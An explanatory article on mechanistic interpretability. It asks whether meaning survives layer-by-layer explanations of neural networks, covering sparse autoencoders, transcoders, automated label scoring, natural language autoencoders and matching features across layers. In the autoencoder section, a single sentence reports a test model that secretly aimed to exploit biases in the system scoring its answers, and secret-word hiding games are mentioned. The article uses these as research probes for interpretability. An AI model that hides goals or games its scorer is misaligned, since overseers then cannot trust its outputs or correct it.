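# Does meaning survive a layer-by-layer explanation of a deep neural network?

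## What it means to explain a network layer by layer

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. It does this in successive steps called layers, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. The numbers it produces are its activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Training, not an engineer, determines what the numbers in the middle of the network stand for. It is an automatic process that adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) to improve the outputs.

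Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for. One way is to go layer by layer, describing what each layer represents and how its contents produce those of the next, and to read the result as one account from input to output. Such an account may or may not stay true as the number of layers grows, and "true" can mean several things.

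### Roots in vision research

The input and output layers of a network are easy to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) observes that in an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the output layer holds class names with their probabilities. The hidden layers between them don't come with such a meaning. According to an old view of deep learning, each neuron combines things detected in the preceding layer into something more abstract. By 2020 many researchers doubted this view. That year the online journal Distill began a series of articles that took it literally and examined InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron.

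Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used a network's weights as evidence that it detects dog heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and cars by combining wheels and windows. One car neuron has weights that favour wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. The dog-head account spans four layers. One pathway handles heads that face left and a mirrored pathway handles heads that face right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to both orientations. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on image networks of this type, Olah reduced the method to two steps, which are to understand all the neurons correctly and then to understand the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight can be interpreted only once both of the neurons it connects are understood. A wrong description of one neuron therefore undermines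 the interpretation of every weight attached to it.

### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that no single description fits them. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. The same problem arises one layer after the car neuron with the wheels and windows, where the network spreads "car" over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

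The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Its smallest example stores two features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on in one of every hundred inputs, independently of the other, both are on in only one of every ten thousand, so rare features can share a dimension with few errors.

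For this reason, interpretability researchers mostly look at directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons. A feature is a direction or a single unit in a layer's activity that somebody treats as standing for one thing. Its label is the short description in human language that a person or a language model gives it.

### Transformers, and three tools for finding features

Today's language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of its own) works on each position alone. Both add their result to the stream:

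$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Since each block only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier blocks added. Whatever layer 3 added is still in the sum at layer 20 unless some block has cancelled it, so layer 3 can influence layer 20 directly, without acting through the layers between them.

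A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features in one layer's activity $h$. It is a separate small model that researchers train to rewrite $h$ as a combination of a few directions out of many:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction for one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training also shrinks the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, but never eliminates it. The researcher chooses how many features the SAE may have. One SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million, and Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of them are ever active. These numbers count features in the SAE, and nobody knows how many the model itself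 has.

An SAE describes what a layer holds. It does not describe how the next layer's contents come about, because the MLP block, with all its own neurons, sits in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output:

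$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it writes to the stream. The direct influence of feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is $z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. The activation changes with the input, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ is fixed, so one number describes the connection for all inputs. A stated influence of this kind is called a link. Shi and colleagues add that the fixed number belongs to the transcoder and describes the network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP block.

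The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) deals with repetition. When something persists in the residual stream, separate transcoders at each layer tend to learn it again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, used features that read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

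Here $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. In one case in the report, cross-layer features at the first layer replace a seven-step chain.

Replacing all of a network's MLP blocks with transcoders produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues note that reconstruction errors in this model can compound from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which hold the part of the activity that the features don't reproduce. The result is an attribution graph, which shows the active features and error nodes and how they influence each other and the output.

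### The chain as a procedure

With features and links in hand, the layer-by-layer explanation becomes a procedure:

1. Begin with the inputs, pixels or tokens, whose meaning everyone knows.
2. Give labels to the features of the first layer.
3. State the links, that is, which of these features raise or lower which later features, and by how much.
4. Label those later features, state their links in turn, and go on until the output, whose meaning everyone also knows.

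The labels and links make up the chain. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer language model is given the words "The National Digital Analytics Group" and an opening parenthesis with the letter N, and it completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. These letter features feed a "say DAG" feature, which promotes the output "DAG".

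Replacing every label with a random string would not change the network's computation. A label is a hypothesis about the network, made by a person or a labelling program, and it can be wrong even when the rest of the explanation is right.

### Numerical, causal and semantic fidelity

An invented network with three layers helps to keep apart the ways in which a chain can be right. Its first layer has two features, with the labels "fur" and "pointed ear", each 0 or 1. They feed a second-layer feature, "cat head", by the rule

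$$\text{head} = \max(0,\ \text{fur} + \text{ear} - 1)$$

so that it is active only when both are. A third-layer feature, "cat", copies that value, and the network outputs "cat" when the value exceeds one half. A fox has fur and pointed ears. The "cat head" feature is active on foxes too.

Numerical fidelity is how closely the explanation's substitute reproduces the network's activations and outputs. Causal fidelity is how accurately the explanation predicts the effects of changing the network's internal activity. Semantic fidelity is how well a feature's verbal label predicts when the feature is active and what it does.

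Suppose first that the substitute uses exactly the rule above. Its numbers match the network's on every photograph, including those of foxes. The explanation predicts that switching off "pointed ear" will make "cat head" and "cat" fall to 0, and it does. Numerical and causal fidelity are perfect, but the label "cat head" is still wrong for foxes. Anyone who reads this chain in words will attribute the network's mistake on a fox to a cat's head that is not in the picture. Olah and colleagues raise a similar worry, that detectors of fur texture and dog bodies could correlate closely yet be importantly different features.

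If we now correct the labels to "furry head with pointed ears" and "furry animal with pointed ears", but the substitute omits a constant, numerical fidelity fails on every photograph because the third-layer value is always 0.2 too low. The labels still fit the right photographs, and every predicted effect of an intervention is correct, because an effect is a difference between two values and the constant cancels. SAEs have a related fault called shrinkage. Shi and colleagues explain that the training penalty on the size of activations reduces their magnitudes even where the same features stay active. Unlike the missing constant, shrinkage would also lead an explanation to understate the size of effects, though it would not necessarily change their order.

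Causal fidelity can fail while numerical and semantic fidelity hold if two things always occur together. Suppose the second-layer feature depends only on ears, but every animal with pointed ears in the test photographs is also furry. A rule that uses both fur and ears then gives the right value on every photograph, and the label "furry head with pointed ears" fits them all. According to this explanation, switching off "fur" inside the network should reduce the head feature to 0, but the feature does not change. A photograph of a hairless sphynx cat would also have exposed the mistake. Numerical and semantic fidelity are always relative to a set of inputs, and a narrow set makes both look better than a broader one would.

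Ameisen and colleagues guard against this last failure. Their error nodes make every activation match the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but the researchers warn that this match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also perturb features and compare the results. Shi and colleagues likewise grade claims about features on a scale that distinguishes preserving a model's behaviour after a substitution, changing that behaviour through the claimed pathway, and predicting the effects of interventions that were not used to fit the account. In real networks, the three kinds of fidelity will often fail together, because a large enough numerical error also ruins causal predictions, but a good score on one is still weak evidence about the others.

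### What the network loses and what the explanation loses

In the toy network, the head feature has the value 1 for both a cat and a fox, so the network has discarded the information about which animal was in the picture. The label "furry head with pointed ears" accurately reflects this loss. The label "cat head" is an error in the explanation, and would be wrong even if the network had discarded nothing.

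Language models illustrate the distinction clearly, because in one strict sense they discard nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard text-generating transformers almost surely give different internal states to different prompts. Because the components of such a model are smooth functions of its weights, a random starting point has probability zero of being a weight setting that gives two particular prompts the same state, and ordinary training does not move the weights to such a setting. The result extends to the full set of states at any layer. Billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same state. The team also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's states by trying candidate tokens at each position until the resulting state matches. Rounding the weights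 or using non-smooth components can break the guarantee, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2, a much-studied early OpenAI model, meets the conditions, and that the remaining difficulty is computing the inverse efficiently.

The proof shows that the activity in a model's late layers still contains the text, so if a chain's labels drift from the truth there, lost text is not the cause. The proof doesn't help much beyond that, because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses, and a reader learns nothing from a vector that determines the whole prompt. Turning that vector into a handful of labelled features discards much of its information. Even a single label loses detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several "floppy ear" detectors in one classifier that differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ears, which the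 label "floppy ear" leaves out.

### Inherited and independent labels

A researcher can arrive at the label "cat head" in two ways. One is to look at the photographs on which the feature is active. This gives an independent label, which doesn't rely on labels from any other layer. The other is to reason that the feature must detect cat heads because it receives links from "fur" and "pointed ear". This gives an inherited label. Mistakes pass from one layer's labels to the next only through inherited labels. For example, the same reasoning labels the third-layer feature "cat" because "cat head" feeds it, which repeats the fox problem in the third layer. A researcher who looked at photographs for the third-layer feature would have seen foxes among them, whatever the second-layer feature had been called.

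A feature can inherit its meaning from features in earlier layers. Dunefsky and colleagues ran blind case studies on the twelve-layer model GPT-2 small. They chose a ninth-layer feature at random and tried to name it from its links alone, without seeing any text that activates it. The links led back to first-layer features whose weights tie them to the semicolon, the opening parenthesis and years such as 1973 and 1971. They also led to a seventh-layer feature, which the researchers took to be about surnames because its strongest links came from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames. From these links they inferred that the ninth-layer feature marks semicolons inside scholarly citations. When they then looked at the texts that activate it, the top examples included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

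The surname label was itself inherited, so here the meaning survived two steps. This is one success from a small set, and the check covered only the texts on which the feature is most active. It could have missed a second use, like the one involving foxes, that appears when the feature is less active.

In practice, researchers mostly mix the two. Of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for calling certain neurons curve detectors, four concern the neuron's own responses and three concern its connections to other layers. Some labels are based on weights but take very little from other labels. For example, a method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the weights to find tokens that activate a transcoder feature, validates them, and describes the feature by those tokens, without a chain of intermediate labels. On about 250 features per layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions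 did as well as or better than ones built from activating examples on most measures, though they missed features that depend on context.

### Two possible outcomes

Errors in a layer-by-layer explanation may accumulate as the chain grows longer. Each layer's explanation would then inherit earlier mistakes and add new ones, so the full explanation could be wrong at the output even if every step looks good. Alternatively, the explanation of layer 40 may be about as accurate as that of layer 4, because errors stay where they arise, cancel out or fade, or because fresh labels correct them.

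We can't tell which of these happens from the quality of the individual steps. Someone can understand every part of a machine and every wire between the parts without understanding the machine, and a few misunderstood parts need not ruin an account of the whole. The answer may also depend on the kind of fidelity. A numerical error in a replacement model affects the next layer's computation however the features are labeled, while a mistake in an independent label affects only the explanation of its own layer.

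## How a feature gets its label, and how label quality changes with depth

A single SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write most labels. The models usually work from passages that activate a feature, so the labels are independent. Labels at layer 40 could still be worse than those at layer 4, either because later features are harder to describe or because the labelling method works less well on them.

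### Writing a description and scoring it

OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023, when its researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Later work applies it to SAE features:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record how active the feature is on every token.
2. Pick the passages where it is most active, often with a few where it is weaker.
3. Show them to a language model, which writes a short description.
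4. Give another model the description and some other passages, and have it predict the feature's activation on each token.
5. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Suppose a feature responds to bad weather, but its strongest passages are all about blizzards, and the label comes out as "snow and ice". The predictions might look like this:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted activation |
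|---|---|---|
| snow | 8 | 9 |
| frost | 6 | 6 |
| fog | 4 | 0 |
| ice (in "ice cream") | 0 | 9 |
| beach | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |

The real activations $a$ average 3 and the predictions $p$ average 4, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-3)(p-4)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-3)^2 \, \sum (p-4)^2}} = \frac{36}{\sqrt{62 \times 102}} \approx 0.45$$

The label wrongly excludes fog and includes ice cream. Leaving those two words out of the test raises the correlation above 0.99, so the label would score as nearly perfect on a test made up of the strongest activations and some random text.

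Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that take less. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The usual score is the probability that an activating example ranks above a non-activating one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions in the table would score 0.61.

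A good score doesn't show whether a label captures what a feature does or only something correlated with it, and a label of the second kind may fail when the data change. OpenAI's researchers pointed out this limit themselves, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, the label "cat head" for the feature that is also active on foxes would get a perfect score on any test set without foxes.

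### What activates a feature, and what the feature does

All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. A label can also describe the feature's effect on the output, and the two descriptions can differ a lot. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When the feature is amplified, the model writes about war. Together, the inputs and the effect on the output suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which would not be clear from either alone.

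The team compared labels based on passages that activate a feature with two kinds of output-based label. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final residual stream into a score for every token, and bases the label on the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and bases the label on the tokens whose scores change most.

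Each label was then tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the network wrote three sets of text, one with this feature amplified and one for each of two other features. A judge read all three and had to choose the set that fit the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

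Labels from activating passages did better on the input test, and output-based labels generally did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, about 86% of labels from activating passages passed the input test, compared with 71% of labels from vocabulary projection. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2, 49% of labels from activating passages passed the output test, compared with 56% of labels from vocabulary projection. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

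Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described different aspects that fit together, in another 23 the output-based label named a more general idea, and in 13 they had no clear relation. The sample contained only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

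Each link in a chain runs from what one feature writes to what activates another. If both features' labels describe only what activates them, the chain omits what the earlier feature writes. A reader who sees "business competition" feeding "military vocabulary" would suspect an error, although the link may be real.

Input-based labels also depend on the text collection. Some SAE features never activate on it and so get no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled such "dead" features in Gemma-2 and wrote prompts from the features' output-based descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP blocks.

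### Depth and the two kinds of label

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined features using only weights, without any text. They compared each feature's encoder vector with the model's input embedding, the table that gives every token its starting vector, to see which tokens should activate the feature. They compared the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the feature promotes. A feature passed if its top tokens formed a coherent group, with similar spellings, similar vectors and scores concentrated on a few tokens.

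In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of features that match input tokens is very high in the first layers, falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the network. The share that matches output tokens starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The two shares cross around layer 11, where both are below 1%.

In Gemma-2, which uses the same table for input and output, both shares are high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. They average about a quarter of all features. The opposite trends in Llama therefore don't hold for every model. In both Llama and Gemma-2, though, features that a few related tokens can describe are scarcest in the middle layers.

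The shares depend on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. For output tokens in Gemma-2-9B, the average ranges from 10% with strict thresholds to 50% with lenient ones, but the pattern across layers hardly changes. To check that the output matches have real effects, they switched off one matching feature at a time and compared the result with switching off a non-matching feature of similar size, active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the matching feature changed the score of its top token more. In Gemma-2-9B, the median change rose from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40.

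Features in the middle layers can be meaningful even though a low share of them meet these criteria. A feature for legal argument, for example, could be active on hundreds of unrelated words and fail every criterion. A list of words is also the wrong kind of label for features that help determine which positions the next attention block draws information from. Liu and Deng confirmed that role by switching these features off too.

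Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw a related trend in their output test, where vocabulary projection does worse in early layers and gradually improves with depth. This is probably because later blocks transform what an early feature writes before it affects the output, while a late feature writes to the output almost directly. An output-based label for an early feature therefore describes an effect that depends on many later blocks, which vocabulary projection skips.

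### Good scores on random networks

Labels written from the passages that activate a feature seem to lose less quality with depth. Heap and colleagues scored such labels at many layers of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, the scores are fairly consistent from layer to layer, but a control in the same study undermines this result as support for a layer-by-layer explanation.

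For the control, the team replaced each network's weights with random numbers, erasing anything it had learned about language, and trained new SAEs on its activity. In many settings, the labels still scored about as well as those for the trained network, and in Pythia-6.9b the curves overlap. The trained network had a clearer lead in the smallest models. The control's scores fell to chance only when every occurrence of a token got its own random starting vector.

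A random network can still preserve which token it received. An SAE trained on its activity finds features for single tokens, and a label like "the word 'river'" is easy to write and confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increases with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but not in random networks. The label scores don't reflect this difference.

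The labels for the random networks do predict when their features are active, so they aren't false. But a high score can't establish that the network learned the feature or uses it. Average scores that stay steady with depth also can't establish that labels capture late layers as well as early ones, because the labels that are easy to confirm may cover only a late layer's simpler features. The team concludes only that average scores are not enough, and does not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

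Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder weights, and a third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 on automated label scoring, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test that edits the model's behaviour through individual features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The third version's directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves real room for learning, so its good results are weaker evidence against SAEs than those of the two versions with fixed random parts.

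Transcoder features, which attribution graphs rely on, may be easier to label than SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found them more interpretable. But an average advantage over SAEs would not show whether transcoder labels get worse with depth, and the comparison would need the same random-network control.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

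Some bad labels come from the explainer, which is given a limited set of passages and tends to summarise what they have in common. Liu and Deng note that its labels are often broad summaries of the surrounding text. Other bad labels come from the SAE, which may divide the network's activity in a way that no short description fits.

Feature splitting is the milder problem. A small SAE might have one feature for cities, while a larger one has separate features for French cities, ports and capitals. All of these labels can be accurate, but the researcher's choice of SAE size determines how specific they are. If two layers have SAEs of different sizes, their labels may not match even if the network represents cities the same way at both.

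Absorption does more damage. Suppose the network represents "city" and "Paris" as two perpendicular directions $c$ and $p$, each of length 1, and the token "Paris" produces $c + p$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, so a training penalty on total activation is 2. The SAE could instead give the Paris feature the direction $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and leave the city feature at zero. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty drops to about 1.41. Training therefore favours a city feature that is active on Lyon and Madrid but inactive on Paris.

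The label "cities" is now too broad, because its feature has exceptions that nobody would guess from the label. The "Paris" feature also carries the information that Paris is a city, so its label is too narrow. A chain for a prompt about Paris would lack the link from "cities" to whatever uses that information later. Label scores may barely drop, because a test with a few dozen passages will often contain none of the exceptions.

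Korznikov and colleagues list absorption and hedging among the known faults of SAEs. In hedging, an SAE with too few features blends several correlated ones into one. A more basic fault, shown by their own experiment, is that an SAE can reproduce a layer's activity well with features that don't belong to the network. The explainer will still label those features. The researchers created artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activity. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, and nearly all of those were the most frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, the best design found almost all of them, while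 another found 3 of the 3,200.

### Reading a layer without features

It is also possible to skip the features and turn a layer's whole activation vector into words. The oldest tool of this kind is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \, \text{Norm}(x_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. The tuned lens replaces $x_\ell$ with $A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$, where $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained separately for each layer to make the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible.

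The logit lens shows only what the model would predict if all later layers did nothing. Its output is often useless in early layers, where vectors are not yet in a form that $W_U$ can decode well. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained map. If its output closely matches the model's final prediction, that prediction is largely recoverable from layer $\ell$. Later layers may not recover it in the same way, though, because the trained map may use correlations that the network doesn't. Both lenses can produce only single tokens as labels.

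Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and generates an estimate of the original vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance. The explanations are often more specific than the broad concepts that SAE features tend to capture.

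Some of what the explanations contain is causally relevant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a result links the model's internal state to its behaviour, but point out that it doesn't show what kind of state it is, because the added vector carries the content of the edit whatever kind of state it is.

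Individual statements are much less reliable. For example, explanations of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes are true more often than claims about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

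A text can contain enough information to identify a vector and still describe it wrongly, which is Šekrst and Geld's main point. Training can reward such a text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to score explanations. The true explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a fluent copy with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is not clearly better than guessing. The false claims were about the text itself, which anyone can check, so claims about the model's own processing remain untested.

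The choice of layer also affects the reading. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model secretly aimed to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. Explanations from autoencoders trained just before the middle of the network mentioned these scoring biases in general, while those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the autoencoder reported it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 vectors than from layer 24 vectors. In a test on six models with a secret word, it also did better on an early layer than on layer 24. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive in both tests. Information missing from one layer's reading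 may therefore well be present elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training made some readings less useful even as reconstruction improved, and that a short final phase that rewarded true claims made the explanations more accurate.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activation vectors, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training vectors came from points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model. In a game where the target model hints at a secret word but never says it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. But the oracles often guess wrong, give no sign of low confidence and don't show how they reached an answer.

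An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that this confound makes oracles hard to evaluate. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues used models that had learned facts about fictional people during training, and gave them prompts containing only a name. Oracles for the open models answered 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Some of the oracles' information must therefore come from beyond the prompt, though not much of it in most models.

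The confound is a particular problem for layer-by-layer explanations. A transformer's states at any layer contain enough information to identify its prompt, so a capable enough reader could in principle recover the text at any depth and describe that. Its descriptions of layers 4 and 40 might then agree because both describe the same prompt, regardless of what the network does at either layer.

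## Whether a label carries over to later layers

The easiest way to label a feature in a later layer is to copy its label from an earlier one. If a feature at layer 10 has the label "city names" and the same feature exists at layer 11, the label should fit there too, without anyone having to look at more text. Copying has a reasonable chance of working in a transformer because what one layer writes can stay in the residual stream for many layers.

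Copying a label to a later layer works when the feature persists. It fails when the network computes a new feature from old ones, as the toy network does when it combines "fur" and "pointed ear". The new feature needs a new label, even though the old labels were right. Copying can also fail when a later feature has almost the same direction but a different effect. A label that describes the earlier feature's effect will then be wrong, though one that describes what activates it may still fit.

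### How researchers match features

Each layer usually has its own SAE, and each SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 at one layer has no particular relation to feature 500 at the next. The quickest way to pair them up uses only the SAEs' weights. The cosine measures how closely the decoder vectors $d$ of two features agree in direction:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

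The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched each feature to the partner with the highest cosine, so several features can share a partner.

A method called SAE Match rules this out. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired all the features of layer $A$ with all the features of layer $B$ at once, one to one, so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible:

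$$P^{(A \to B)} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_i \lVert d^A_i - d^B_{P(i)} \rVert^2 = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i d^A_i \cdot d^B_{P(i)}$$

$P$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The two forms are equal because each squared distance is the sum of the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product, and the squared lengths add up to the same total in every pairing.

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and a "dog" feature has a cosine of 0.9 with later feature X and 0.8 with Y, while a "wolf" feature has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Matching each feature separately to the most similar later feature would pair both with X. SAE Match gives each feature a different partner and maximizes the total similarity, so it pairs "dog" with Y and "wolf" with X (0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1). It also pairs features that have no real counterpart, so the distance between partners matters. Balagansky and colleagues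 found that closer partners were more likely to have labels with the same meaning.

The SAEs in this experiment have an activation threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. A feature stays at zero until its input exceeds the threshold. Activity in the residual stream grows with depth, and the thresholds grow with it, but the decoder vectors don't show this growth. SAE Match therefore moves the threshold into the weights, a step called folding:

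$$e'_i = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b'_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d'_i = \theta_i \, d_i, \qquad \theta'_i = 1$$

In these formulas, $e_i$ is the encoder vector and $b_i$ is its constant. The activation shrinks by a factor of $\theta_i$ and the decoder vector grows by the same factor, so the SAE's output doesn't change. The length of the decoder vector now reflects the size of the activity at its layer. Folding improved the matches, both in distance and in how well the labels agreed.

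Features can also be matched by their activity instead of their weights. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. It reports the correlation between two features' activations and three measures of how often the features are active together. "Necessity" is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is, and "sufficiency" is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.

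Comparing the activity of features in different layers can reveal a match even if the direction has changed, but it requires a lot of text, and rare features may be active together too seldom to judge. Neither comparing activity nor comparing directions shows that one feature influences the other. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features, those with higher correlations tended to have larger effects on their partners, but the relation was weak.

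### How far labels agree

Balagansky and colleagues used SAE Match to test how well labels carry over to distant layers in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They matched features at layers 10, 12 and 20 to features in every later layer, using two methods. Direct matching compares the starting layer with the later layer in one step. Composed matching goes one layer at a time, matching each feature to one in the next layer until it reaches the later layer.

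The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. GPT-4o had written them independently for each layer. Another language model scored the two labels of each matched pair 1 if they were different, 2 if they might mean the same thing and 3 if they did. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, from 100 paths across 16 layers.

Agreement declined gradually with the distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers. Composed matches did about as well as direct ones between nearby layers, especially late in the network, but did worse as the distance grew.

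All three starting points are in the part of the network where matching works best. When the team compared neighbouring layers throughout the model, the judge rated almost no pairs as the same before layer 10, so the five-layer range may not hold for the early layers.

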